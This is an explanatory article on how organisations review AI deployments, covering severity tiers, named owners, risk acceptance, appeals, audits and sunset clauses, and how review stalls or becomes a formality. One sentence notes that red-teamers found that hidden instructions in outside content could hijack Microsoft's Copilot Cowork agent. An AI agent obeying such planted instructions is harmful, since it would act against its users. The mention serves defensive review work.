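# Designing review processes for AI deployment: owners, severity levels, deadlines, appeals, audits and sunset clauses

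## What an AI review body decides and how a case passes through it

An AI review body is the committee or office that decides whether an organisation may deploy an AI system, and on what conditions. Deploying a system means using it for real tasks, such as writing up consultations in a hospital or picking out claims for inspection in a benefits office. In health care, almost every health system now has an intake committee for new AI tools, according to DHInsights' trade-press article *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026).

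A review body usually examines a use of AI rather than a product. The City of Boise's *4.30qq Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Use and Governance Procedure*, which the Idaho city approved in January 2026, applies only after the city has bought a system and treats each new or significantly changed use as a new case. If the city had cleared a chat assistant for drafting letters, a department that wanted to use it to sort complaints would need a new review.

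### Where review bodies sit and who has the last word

North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital in Vermont, got its AI committee because of a question about consent. In early 2025 it was considering an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, and its physicians asked whether patients had to agree first. The hospital's ethics committee said they did, and recommended a standing group to handle the next such question. Batchelder and Dale (2026), in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, describe the result: clinicians, IT staff, compliance officers and ethicists, some of them AI enthusiasts and some with no experience of it at all. (Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder's consultancy sponsored the article, so it is a better guide to how the process is laid out than to how well it works.)

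Local governments tend to put an official in charge of AI reviews. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template in which agencies fill in their own names and titles, gives this role to a chief AI officer and allows for the city council to approve the riskiest proposals. Large companies review AI on a different scale. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses". These are uses that could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Most of the reviews cover technology Microsoft builds, but its rules now also apply to other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys.

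AI developers have review bodies for their own models. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, examines whether the safeguards on a highly capable model are good enough. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Some review bodies only recommend, and someone else decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. North Country's committee also recommends. In Boise, analysts and IT staff assess proposals and give advice, departments and city leadership decide, and the chief information officer rules on high-risk uses that need escalation. In such arrangements, the power that defines a review body belongs to the official who can approve or reject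 a proposal after hearing the advice. Anyone trying to understand an organisation's process should identify that official first, because a department can fail to follow advice without anyone having decided to overrule it.

### What the body can decide

Before deployment, the body can approve a proposal, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Much of its practical effect comes from the conditions. North Country's committee decided what kind of consent patients must give for the ambient scribe and ensured they could opt out. Boise's procedure mentions prescribed prompts, human review steps and limits on data.

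Refusals are harder to find in public documents, but the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes one. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for an ambient scribe when the vendor could not meet the system's requirements on patient data. CommonSpirit's 25-member governance committee dropped the vendor.

Once a system is running, the review body can also pause or retire it. A *pause* is a temporary halt with stated conditions for restarting. *Retirement* is permanent removal from use.

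Many procedures also let reviewers postpone a decision. North Country's committee can defer a proposal, and the GovAI Coalition's template lets reviewers ask for revisions before they approve. This is sensible when much of the form is blank. But a body that can defer without limit can effectively refuse a proposal without giving a reason, which leaves the department with no decision to appeal.

### Why a licence or a test result is not enough

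A review body judges whether one particular organisation should use an AI product, with its own staff and on its own patients or residents, while a regulator that licenses the product judges whether the manufacturer may sell it for a stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates AI that qualifies as a medical device. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) points out that many administrative and note-taking tools fall outside the agency's authority, so the hospital's own review may be the only one they receive.

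A licensed product can still be wrong for a given hospital. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between authorising a product and being ready to use it locally. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* concludes that the institution stays responsible for local authorisation, whatever documents the vendor supplies. Its oversight body should decide the permitted and prohibited uses, the responsible clinician, the measures to monitor and the procedure for updates. OpenAI also keeps legal duties and internal review in separate documents. When OpenAI (2026) published a framework for its obligations under Californian and European rules, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its process and included practices beyond what the law requires.

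Reviewers need technical tests to measure how a model behaves, but those measurements alone cannot decide a case. For example, testers of Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 noticed that the model could put children into pictures when the request only implied them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless pictures. A test can count those pictures, but someone has to decide how many are acceptable to lose. The team accepted the loss because the risk concerned children.

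Who ran the test also matters. In the GovAI Coalition's template, the vendor fills in a fact sheet on training data, test data, performance and the conditions under which the system performs poorly. Joyce and colleagues also want local validation, ideally in the planned workflow and on the hospital's own patients, but concede that this is not always possible. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) makes testing, independent review and signed risk acceptance separate requirements for high-impact uses in federal agencies.

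### A city with sixty proposals a month

Suppose a city government receives 60 AI proposals a month. Before deployment, its review body assigns each proposal to one of three *tiers*, or severity levels, which determine how much review the proposal receives. We use this simple, invented example to explain each mechanism that follows.

| Tier | Example | Proposals a month | Reviewer hours each | Total hours |
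|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Assistant that drafts internal memos | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Medium | Tool that sorts building-permit applications into simple and complex | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| High | Score that flags benefit claims for possible fraud | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| All | | 60 | | 345 |

The reviewers have 400 hours a month between them, 55 more than the intake requires. The three high-tier proposals make up a twentieth of the intake but take more than half of the required hours. A fourth in the same month would bring the total to 405 hours, more than the reviewers have.

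The GovAI Coalition's template gives the most weight to how bad the potential harm is and whether the people affected can opt out, which suggests why the examples are classified as they are. An employee reads every memo the drafting assistant produces and can ignore it. The permit tool can make an applicant wait longer, but a clerk can move a misplaced file. Claimants cannot opt out of the fraud score, and a false flag could delay the money they live on. Under federal rules, AI for detecting benefit fraud is presumed to be high-impact when an agency bases its decision mainly on the AI's output.

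### The fraud score, from form to retirement

The case starts when the city's benefits department fills in an intake form. City of Boise staff ask about the problem, the desired outcome, the decision the AI will support, the people who will use it or be affected by it, the data involved and any early concerns about fairness. The GovAI Coalition's longer questionnaire also covers who has the authority to stop the system and how the service would continue without it. At this step, the system gets a named *owner*, the person who answers for it. Reviews and decisions also need owners, and the same person should not own all three.

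Some AI comes into use without anyone submitting an intake form. Vendors switch on new features in software that the organisation already runs, so the Coalition's template allows a vendor's update to trigger a review. Staff also use AI tools without permission, and an intake process does not detect this use, known as *shadow AI*.

Next the proposal gets a tier. In Boise, a liaison officer from the IT department makes the first judgement, with help if needed, and low-risk uses of approved tools can go straight to implementation with basic guidance and training. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions, and software then routes the case to the matching requirements; uses in the company's "restricted" categories cannot proceed. Fixed questions should make the sorting more consistent, but they may miss unusual cases. When the tier is unclear, the Coalition advises choosing the higher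 one. The fraud score's tier is clear, and it goes to full review.

Joyce and colleagues describe a way to run such a review in a hospital, and the city can follow the same process. A deployment team, which knows the tool and the work it will change, submits test results, a list of known risks and a monitoring plan. A separate governance team works out what it still needs to know, asks for more evidence or changes to the plan, and reports to the governance body. The two teams should share as few people as possible. For the fraud score, the governance team would want to know how often the model flags honest claimants in this city, whether it does so more often for some groups, and what an investigator sees on the screen beside the score.

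A *service level* is a published target that sets a time limit for a step and how often the reviewers must meet it. The *default on expiry* determines whether a case is approved, refused or escalated to someone more senior if the deadline passes without a decision. If one requirement makes no sense for this system, the body can grant a *waiver*, a recorded permission to skip it. The 60 hours go into the *cost record*, a running account of the staff time and delay that review causes, alongside what the reviewers find.

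Suppose the reviewers favour approval on the condition that an investigator reads the file before any payment stops. Some honest claimants will still face an investigation. *Risk acceptance* is an authorised person's signed decision to deploy the system despite the risks that remain. Under Microsoft's rules for the applications it deploys, teams are asked to record the remaining risk and the reason for going ahead, so a later reader can check the decision against that record. If approval is refused, the department can appeal. A claimant who disputes a flag needs a separate appeal against the system's output, and a city can easily forget to provide both.

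After a system is approved, someone still needs to check that it meets the conditions of approval before it goes live. In Boise, the liaison officer and the department confirm that the agreed safeguards are in place, that cybersecurity staff have looked at any restricted or private data, and that users have been trained or will be. Under the Coalition's template, the agency publishes the approved system in an online inventory. A cautious city would then begin with a limited release, as Microsoft did with Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and schedules meetings. Microsoft released it to an early-access programme in March 2026 and to general customers in June.

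The next stage is monitoring. Joyce and colleagues want the deployment team to set alarm thresholds before launch, along with a fallback procedure in case the tool has to go offline. The review body can add a *sampling audit*, a later check of a random sample of its own approvals or of the system's decisions. If the score starts flagging every claimant who has recently moved house, the failure gets an *incident severity*, which sets who must respond and how fast. Severity is separate from the tier, so a low-tier system can still have a serious incident, and a bad enough failure leads to a pause.

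Monitoring after launch is less developed than review at intake. Boise's procedure states that the city does not expect its IT and analytics staff to monitor every use continuously, and DHInsights identifies the period eighteen months after launch as the weak stage in health systems.

Approvals should also expire. A *sunset clause* ends an approval, a requirement or the review body on a set date unless someone renews it. Batchelder and Dale report that North Country does a re-evaluation every year and a review after major upgrades. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, describes a company in a highly regulated industry with a mandatory "look back", in which reviewers check whether the risk level of earlier initiatives has changed. If the city does not renew the fraud score, then under Boise's division of labour IT staff would shut the system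 down and deal with its data, the department would find another way to choose claims for inspection, and the city clerk would advise on which records to keep.

### Two ways to fail

Paralysis occurs when review takes so long, or demands so much, that worthwhile systems are not deployed and staff start to bypass the process. Rubber-stamping means approving cases without any scrutiny that could change the outcome.

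A small change of rule could give the city either paralysis or rushed approval. If every proposal got the ten hours of a medium-tier review, the month's intake would need 600 hours. The reviewers would finish 40 cases, and the queue would grow by 20 every month, most of them harmless drafting tools. If every proposal got one hour, the whole intake would take 60 hours and nobody would wait, but the fraud score would get no more review time than the memo assistant. Paralysis is easier to notice because people complain about the queue, and van der Meulen and colleagues found a financial firm whose board ordered a redesign after exactly that. Rushed approval is harder to notice because the turnaround figures look excellent.

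## How review bodies stall or become a formality

A review body can have tiers, written principles and committees with clear powers, and still halt low-risk work. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe how this happened at "FinCo", their pseudonym for a global financial services firm, drawing on their 2025 interviews with 17 of its leaders.

### Delay and shadow AI at FinCo

When generative AI arrived in late 2022, FinCo's employees started using unapproved tools to draft client messages, summarise reports and write marketing copy. This alarmed executives because a data breach can threaten a firm's survival in their industry. In response, staff from the data, IT and ethics units wrote principles, including a ban on automated decision-making. The board asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people. New review committees rated each proposal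 by risk. Regional committees met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee met quarterly to review high-risk ones.

FinCo sorted proposals into tiers, but a proposal's tier only determined which committee reviewed it. Even the safest proposals had to wait for a meeting. One low-risk AI agent prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. The policy was already out of date when FinCo finished it.

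The firm had also built FinGPT, an internal gateway to approved language models, so that employees could experiment safely. It blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information, but employees still needed sign-off from both the legal team and a review committee before they could use it. The risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria outside the committees, and nobody coordinated them. Committee members focused on risk consistently outnumbered those arguing for new uses.

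Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, and vendors began pitching directly to business leaders who could not get anything approved through the official route. Van der Meulen and colleagues report that shadow AI became more widespread than before the committees existed. An employee who wanted a report summarised needed two sign-offs to use FinGPT, so opening a public chatbot in a browser was easier.

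The case is weaker evidence that delay caused the growth in shadow AI. The researchers give no count of unapproved tools before or after, and generative AI was spreading quickly in those years, so unapproved use might have grown under a faster process too. Unapproved use also began before FinCo had any committees. The interviews better support the narrower claim that some teams gave up on the official route because it was slow.

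Van der Meulen and colleagues use FinCo to argue for lighter governance. They cite their earlier research on other firms, which found that organisations with well-developed minimal policies halved the average time they took to make complex decisions. They do not report how FinCo's own redesign turned out.

Shadow AI also distorts the information a review body has. If departments stop submitting their riskier proposals, the body sees safer cases and approves a larger share of them. It also records fewer incidents among the systems it approved, so its statistics improve even though its oversight has weakened.

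### What a 90% approval rate can mean

The best figures on boards that approve nearly everything come from software change control. Many firms have a *change advisory board*, a committee that assesses and schedules changes to live computer systems. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gathered data on more than one million changes that 23 firms made in 2019. The firms' boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards were performing "flight control" rather than providing assurance. Even so, company directors who answered its confidential questionnaire were generally confident that they could assess risks and approve major changes.

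A high approval rate does not prove that a board is rubber-stamping proposals. Teams that know what the board will refuse can fix a weak proposal before submitting it, or never submit it. Most doctoral candidates pass their final examination for much the same reason. A board may also demand changes and then approve the revised version, which adds another approval to the log.

An approval rate doesn't measure whether review led departments to change their systems, for example by removing a data source or adding a human check. If the city from the previous section approves 54 of its 60 proposals in a month, its approval rate is 90% whether the reviewers' questions led to changes in 20 of the approved systems or in none.

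Clean audits are just as ambiguous. At another financial firm that van der Meulen and colleagues studied, a data platform team included a risk officer from the first day and later passed a full-scale audit with no findings. The researchers plausibly credit the officer's early involvement, but an undemanding audit would have produced the same result.

A year with *no* refusals is more suspicious, especially at high volume. The FCA's firms made nearly 68,000 major changes in 2019, an average of almost 3,000 each, or about a dozen every working day. A board facing that many could not examine most of them closely. (The FCA does not say how large the firms with no refusals were, so their boards may have had far fewer to consider.)

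### Do outside approvals prevent failures?

Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time in the FCA's data, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Major changes generally got the most scrutiny because they were riskier, so their higher incident rate doesn't show that review boards were ineffective. Participants in the FCA's workshops attributed the higher rate to complexity and to the difficulty of breaking major changes into smaller parts. If major changes would have caused incidents 8% of the time without a board, and review cut that to 3.8%, they would still cause incidents more than twice as often as the average change.

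To measure the boards' effect, we would need similar major changes that skipped them. Emergency changes come closest, because firms rush or shorten some of the usual checks. Only 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly less than average. But an emergency change often repairs something already broken, and the FCA notes that staff may already have an incident open for the same problem. The low figure could therefore reflect how firms log incidents as much as how often these changes cause them.

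The FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of changes that led to incidents than firms with newer arrangements. This may well be because reviewers learn which changes go wrong and teams learn what reviewers need. Firms may also overhaul their governance after a run of failures, in which case new arrangements would accompany failures even if they had no effect. These explanations are hard to separate in a sample of 23 firms.

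A longer line of research surveys software professionals. It began with surveys on "DevOps", in which the people who write software work closely with the people who run it, and continues at DORA, a research team now at Google Cloud. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) analysed more than 9,200 responses. Teams that needed outside approval to release a change delivered much more slowly, restored service no faster after a failure, and had only negligibly fewer failed changes. Review by colleagues within the technical team was associated with better performance.

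The finding on failed changes is weaker evidence against review than it appears, because the researchers did not find that the failure rate correlated with any specific practice, including automated testing. If the failure rate did not reflect the benefits of testing, it might well not have reflected the benefits of good review either.

Forsgren, Humble and Kim's 2018 book *Accelerate*, which Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes, went further, linking outside approval to slower recovery from failures as well as slower delivery. It again found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate.

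DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) examined heavy approval processes again, with almost 1,000 respondents. DORA's *Survey Questions* measure heavy approval by how far respondents agree with two statements: that a senior manager must approve all significant changes, and that an external body must approve changes to live systems. People in organisations with this kind of process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It also reported that its data supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow teams down, so that they release larger batches of changes less often and more of those changes fail.

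The result on speed is easy to believe, and it partly follows from how DORA grouped respondents. One of the four measures it used was the time from finishing a piece of code to running it for real users, and waiting for a board adds to that time.

The result on failures needs more caution, for several reasons:

- DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so the sample leans towards organisations that already know about DevOps.
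- Respondents estimated their own failure rates. The typical answer in the lowest group was that 46–60% of changes caused a problem that needed fixing, while the FCA's firms logged incidents for 1.6%. The organisations and definitions differ, but a gap that wide is a reason not to lean on the exact numbers.
- The link between approvals and performance met a looser test of statistical significance (p < 0.05) than most links in DORA's model (p < 0.001).
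- DORA surveyed everyone at a single point in time, so cause and effect could run the other way. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. In that case failures produce boards, and boards would go with failures even if they did some good.

Old technology could also lead to both heavy review and failed changes. The FCA found more failed changes at firms that relied more on ageing systems, and those firms may have good reason to review releases more cautiously.

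### What later surveys added

DORA mostly stopped asking about approval by an outside body in its later surveys. The *Survey Questions* for its 2022 and 2023 reports include no item on it. In 2023, DORA asked how long code review takes, and its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) found 50% higher delivery performance in teams with faster reviews. A later set of *Survey Questions*, used for a report on generative AI, includes an item on how long approval takes. Answers about speed don't show whether an outside board catches problems. DORA's guidance on change approval still rests on the 2019 results.

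Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey of more than 2,400 people, looked at approval itself. It found that firms with highly "orthodox" approval processes were nine times more likely to have very inefficient change management. This is further evidence on delay, though it comes from companies that sell automation tools and does not show whether the approvals prevented harm.

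The wider claim that speed and stability go together now looks less secure. RedMonk, an analyst firm, noticed that in DORA's 2024 results the medium-performing group had a lower failure rate than the high-performing one. DORA (2024) also associated a 25% increase in AI adoption with 1.3% faster approvals and less stable delivery, and suggested that change management might need to adapt. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reported that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability. An organisation that speeds up approval should not assume that it has also made its releases safer.

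All of this evidence concerns software changes, so it applies only partly to AI review. In its surveys, DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades a service and needs a fix. Staff tend to notice such failures quickly and can often reverse them. A fraud score could wrongly flag honest claimants for a year without causing an outage, and it would not count toward the failure rate. Colleagues on the same team can check each other's code, but they are badly placed to decide whether a city should score benefit claimants at all. DORA's findings are a decent argument against sending every software update and memo assistant to a central committee, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the fraud score needs an outside review.

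### How delay produces rubber-stamping

Paralysis and rubber-stamping look like opposites, but the first can lead to the second.

When every review takes months, departments have a reason to put more into each submission. The city's benefits department might stop proposing tools separately and submit a single "digital casework" package containing a letter drafter, a document search and the fraud score. Refusing the package because of the score would hold up two tools that nobody objects to, so the reviewers would be tempted to approve all three with a few loose conditions.

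Delays also make it harder to refuse a project. While the case waits in the queue, the department may sign a contract, train its staff and promise savings in next year's budget. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw at that point has to stop a project that was only an idea six months earlier.

Departments that cannot wait for a review look for ways to avoid it. Some use shadow AI, as at FinCo. Others may relabel their work as urgent. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total in the FCA's data, but some firms classified almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA links emergency changes to old technology, which may well be the main reason. But any review body with an urgent route should monitor how many cases use it, because a long ordinary queue gives departments a reason to call their work urgent.

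Eventually somebody senior loses patience and wants the queue cleared. If the city had given every proposal ten hours for six months, 120 cases would be waiting, and clearing them alongside the next month's 60 would leave the reviewers about two hours for each. The fraud score would get two hours instead of 60 hours, even though nobody had decided that it deserved less scrutiny. If one of the hurried approvals goes wrong, the obvious remedy is to add another sign-off, which makes the next queue longer. DORA's guidance warns about this cycle in software, where adding process after a failure increases both waiting times and batch sizes.

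The evidence for these links is uneven. DORA's data support the link from approvals to larger batches and more failures, with the weaknesses described above. The FCA likewise found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. FinCo supports the link from delay to workarounds. The final link, from a long queue to careless approval, is a reasonable inference about people under pressure, but neither the FCA nor DORA measured it.

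### Rituals of verification

Pressure can explain why tired reviewers approve cases with little scrutiny, but not why an organisation would keep a review process that changes almost nothing even when there is no queue.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, the accounting scholar Michael Power described audits as "rituals of verification". People who cannot inspect an organisation's work themselves, such as shareholders, ministers or the public, want assurance that someone has. A signed report gives them that assurance, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the audit would have caught a serious problem. An audit can therefore keep its standing without being effective. When an audited organisation fails spectacularly, people usually call for more auditing.

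Power also explained how audits stop examining the work they are supposed to check. Inspecting the work is expensive, so auditors examine the organisation's own controls instead, such as whether a policy exists or whether somebody signed the form. Organisations learn to produce the records that auditors want. The work itself may then carry on unchanged, which Power called *decoupling*. Alternatively, the audit may reshape the work around whatever is easy to audit, which he called *colonisation*.

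It is not hard to imagine this happening to the fraud score. The form asks whether the vendor has tested for bias, the vendor supplies a test report, and a reviewer ticks the box. The report might cover claimants in a different region with a different benefits system. Anyone who later audited the file would find it complete. (New York City's law on hiring tools requires a bias audit, but sets no score that a tool must reach.)

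Power's theory describes how review can become a ritual, but it cannot establish that a particular board's review has become one. It is also too easy to apply, because a sceptic can call a board that refuses nothing a ritual and a board that refuses the occasional weak case a more convincing ritual. Paperwork can also reveal real problems. For example, a department filling in a form may discover that it has no plan for running the service without the tool. The theory is most useful for testing each step of a review by asking whether the result would differ if the system were dangerous. The box about bias testing fails this test because its result would be the same either way.

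### Data that would separate useful review from rubber-stamping

To find out whether its scrutiny made any difference, a review body needs to know what changed during review, which an approval rate doesn't show. The simplest method is to keep the first version of each proposal alongside the approved version, with a note of what prompted each change.

| What to record | Suggests useful review | Suggests rubber-stamping |
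|---|---|---|
| Differences between the first and approved versions | Changes to the system, its data or its use | Changes only to the wording of the form |
| Proposals that departments withdraw | Reasons concern a flaw they found while preparing for review | Almost none, or reasons concern only the wait |
| Reviewer hours per case | Far more for high-tier cases | Much the same for every case |
| Causes of later incidents | Reviewers had often named the risk and set a safeguard | The warning was in the file and nobody raised it |

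Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest tracking decision times alongside incidents. In their view, longer decision times and growing shadow AI are signs of too much governance, while more incidents or gaps in the audit trail are signs of too little. Tracking both makes sense because a review body can improve either set of figures by making the other worse.

None of these records shows what would have happened without the review. For low-tier proposals, the city could find out by randomly sending half to a full committee and half to a quick check. It receives 45 a month, so each group would contain 270 after a year. But if 1.6% led to an incident, as with the FCA's software changes, the city would expect about four incidents in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. It would learn more by having someone inspect the systems in both groups afterwards and count the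 defects, which should be more common than incidents, or by pooling its results with other cities.

The city should not skip review of high-tier proposals to run an experiment, and 36 cases a year would be too few for one anyway. It could instead ask a second panel to assess some of the same proposals without seeing the first decision. If the panels often disagree, the outcome depends heavily on who reviews the proposal. Panels that agree may share a blind spot, so the city could also submit an occasional test proposal with a deliberate, serious flaw, such as a fraud score validated on the wrong population, and see whether the reviewers find it.

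## Who owns the system, the review and the risk

A planted test proposal is only useful if somebody is responsible for planting it and for changing the process when reviewers miss the flaw. That job is separate from reviewing proposals, running an AI system or accepting its risks. An organisation therefore has four roles to fill:

- The *system owner* runs the AI system in daily use, keeps to the conditions of approval and responds when the system fails.
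- The *case reviewer* examines one proposal and writes down what is wrong with it.
- The *risk accepter* reads the review and then signs the risk acceptance or refuses to.
- The *process owner* answers for the review process as a whole, including whether proposals reach it, who reviews them and whether the reviews catch anything.

One manager could reasonably own the city's memo assistant and also accept its risk. For the fraud score, giving one person two roles removes a check. A reviewer who also owns the system is judging their own work, and a risk accepter who also runs the review process may choose a reviewer who is likely to agree with them.

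People often use "approval" for both the reviewer's conclusion and the risk accepter's signature, which hides a difference in responsibility. The reviewer is responsible for the quality of the advice, while the risk accepter is responsible for what happens to claimants if the city goes ahead, even if the reviewer recommended doing so.

### The roles in M-25-21

M-25-21 is the memorandum on AI that the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers most of the same topics under different names.

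Each agency had 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who owns the review process. The officer keeps the agency's inventory of AI uses, sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact (broadly, those that significantly affect people's rights or safety), and arranges an independent review of those uses. The officer must rank highly enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary, the agency's second-in-command, and in the largest agencies must be a senior executive.

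The same officer must also promote AI. The White House described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to Engadget's *White House wants federal agencies to maximize the use of 'American AI'*. The Department of the Interior (2025) makes its officer responsible for both the independent review process and making the workforce "AI-ready". An officer has a reason to want short reviews if judged by the number of new AI tools, or long ones if blamed only for incidents. Agencies could reduce both problems by judging the officer on both delays and missed risks.

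Large agencies also had 90 days to convene a governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair, and members come from offices such as IT, budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights. A chair that senior can settle a dispute between a department that wants a tool and a privacy office that objects to it. Under the memorandum, the board coordinates and governs AI issues but doesn't have to approve each use. Not every agency met the deadline. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general was still calling for a board there in September 2026.

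For a high-impact use, the agency writes an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible harms. Someone inside the agency who took no part in development reads it and notes any concerns or gaps. Those comments go into the file and to the person who will accept the risk, who then signs. This process is separate from the security authorisation that federal IT systems need, so a system can pass that authorisation before anyone has accepted the risk that it will make bad decisions about people.

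The independence requirement is fairly weak. The reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but can work for the director who wants it. The reviewer comments on the impact assessment, and so can meet the requirement without ever trying the system.

### The lowest appropriate level

M-25-21 tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". A footnote encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the result the agency wants from using the AI.

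A manager who runs permit applications knows what problems a misplaced file causes and can decide within a week. A deputy secretary would need a briefing first and would probably follow its advice.

The official who answers for the outcome usually wants the system and may see only part of the harm. The head of a fraud unit, for example, gets credit for fraud found, while complaints about late payments go to another team. The memorandum leaves "appropriate" largely undefined, but a workable test is to find the lowest-ranking official who answers for both the benefit and the harm and is free to refuse. A team manager meets this test for the memo assistant, but the head of the fraud unit does not meet it for the fraud score.

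Low-level decisions can also add up to a risk that nobody accepted. If 45 managers each approve a harmless drafting tool, and most of the tools depend on the same vendor, one outage could interrupt much of the city's routine paperwork. The process owner could spot this shared dependence, which no single manager would have seen, if the city keeps a central inventory.

### When a role is empty, shared or powerless

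Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the memorandum's safeguards to high-impact uses or stop using them. NASA had one such use, and a spokesperson said it had the proper guardrails. But NASA's updated inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Without that review, the person accepting the risk relies on the development team's account of its own system.

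The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles federal hiring and benefits policy, relies heavily on a governance board. Under its *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the board reviews impact assessments, decides which uses are high-impact and approves each move from one development phase to the next. It meets at least quarterly. If it met only quarterly, a team that became ready at a random time between meetings would wait about six and a half weeks on average. A system needs three approvals to go from sandbox to development, pilot and production, so the average total wait would be nearly 20 weeks.

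A committee also makes it harder to say who decided. The lawyer on a board may assume the data specialist checked the error rates, while the data specialist assumes the programme office did. OPM's plan does not name an individual who accepts the risk of a given system, although M-25-21 requires one person's signature. The simplest fix is for the committee to advise and one named official to sign.

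OPM's Chief AI Officer is also its chief information officer. The information office builds AI infrastructure, gave AI assistants to all the agency's knowledge workers and manages the inventory. That official is also vice-chair of the board that reviews the results. M-25-21 allows an existing official to take on the AI role, and a small agency may have nobody else with the expertise. But when one official holds both roles, the case reviewer for anything the information office builds should come from outside that office.

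Other departments rely less on their boards for individual cases. Under the *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a board meets at least twice a year and oversees major decisions. HHS reported 271 AI uses for 2024 and expected nearly twice as many in 2025. At two meetings a year, the board would have to consider about 270 uses per meeting, so most of the work has to happen elsewhere. Under the *Treasury Compliance Plan*, the Treasury Department's bureaus identify and assess their own uses, a central office checks for consistency, and the board joins bureau officials in overseeing high-impact uses.

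A role can also go to someone who lacks the power to carry it out. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, draws on a working group of six US health systems and interviews with others, and reports that some systems require a named person to monitor every AI tool. This is a good rule, but suppose a hospital names a ward manager to monitor a tool that the IT department bought on a five-year contract. The manager can report that the alerts are getting worse, but can't take the tool offline or make the vendor fix them.

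Parker and colleagues also found that the final decision-maker varied between systems. It could be whoever paid for the tool, the review team or a larger governance group, or senior executives. Any of these can work if the decision-maker is free to refuse. A junior official who is asked to accept the risk after a director has announced the launch doesn't have that freedom, so their signature shows only that they were asked to sign.

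### Microsoft and the Veterans Health Administration

Microsoft has both central and embedded staff working on responsible AI. Its Responsible AI Council, led by its president and its chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. The members are corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. Below them, leaders in each division put the rules into practice, with help from "responsible AI champions" in product groups. A central Office of Responsible AI handles Sensitive Uses.

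Microsoft divided the work on its Copilot Cowork agent between central reviewers and the product team. The central Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content that could hijack the agent. The product team then designed and ran the tests for those risks and built the safeguards. Microsoft also describes assessment teams that check the results before release, but it doesn't say who accepts the remaining risk for a product like this one.

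The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the hospital system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had a much looser arrangement for AI chat tools. It authorised two, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patient information. Staff could enter clinical details and use the answers in medical decisions and notes. The department's inspector general warned of a potential patient safety risk in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026).

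No one clearly owned the process at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says* reports that inspectors found "an informal collaboration" between the acting director of the VA's National AI Institute and its Chief AI Officer. VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors also found only limited coordination with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety, an obvious source of reviewers who knew hospitals but hadn't championed the tools.

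VA OIG published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), in June. The inspectors found that VA leaders had compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised the responsibility of individual users. The leaders had classed an ambient scribe as high-impact, which triggered testing and human oversight, but had not classed the chat tools that way.

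Relying on users places responsibility at too low a level. A doctor can check one summary against one patient's record, but can't measure how often the tool leaves out a drug allergy across all VHA hospitals, or change the tool. The inspectors linked the choice to leaders' reading of M-25-21. FedScoop quotes their concern that an emphasis on "reducing barriers to innovation" had influenced oversight decisions and left risk management insufficient. The memorandum presses agencies to cut bureaucracy, but it also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

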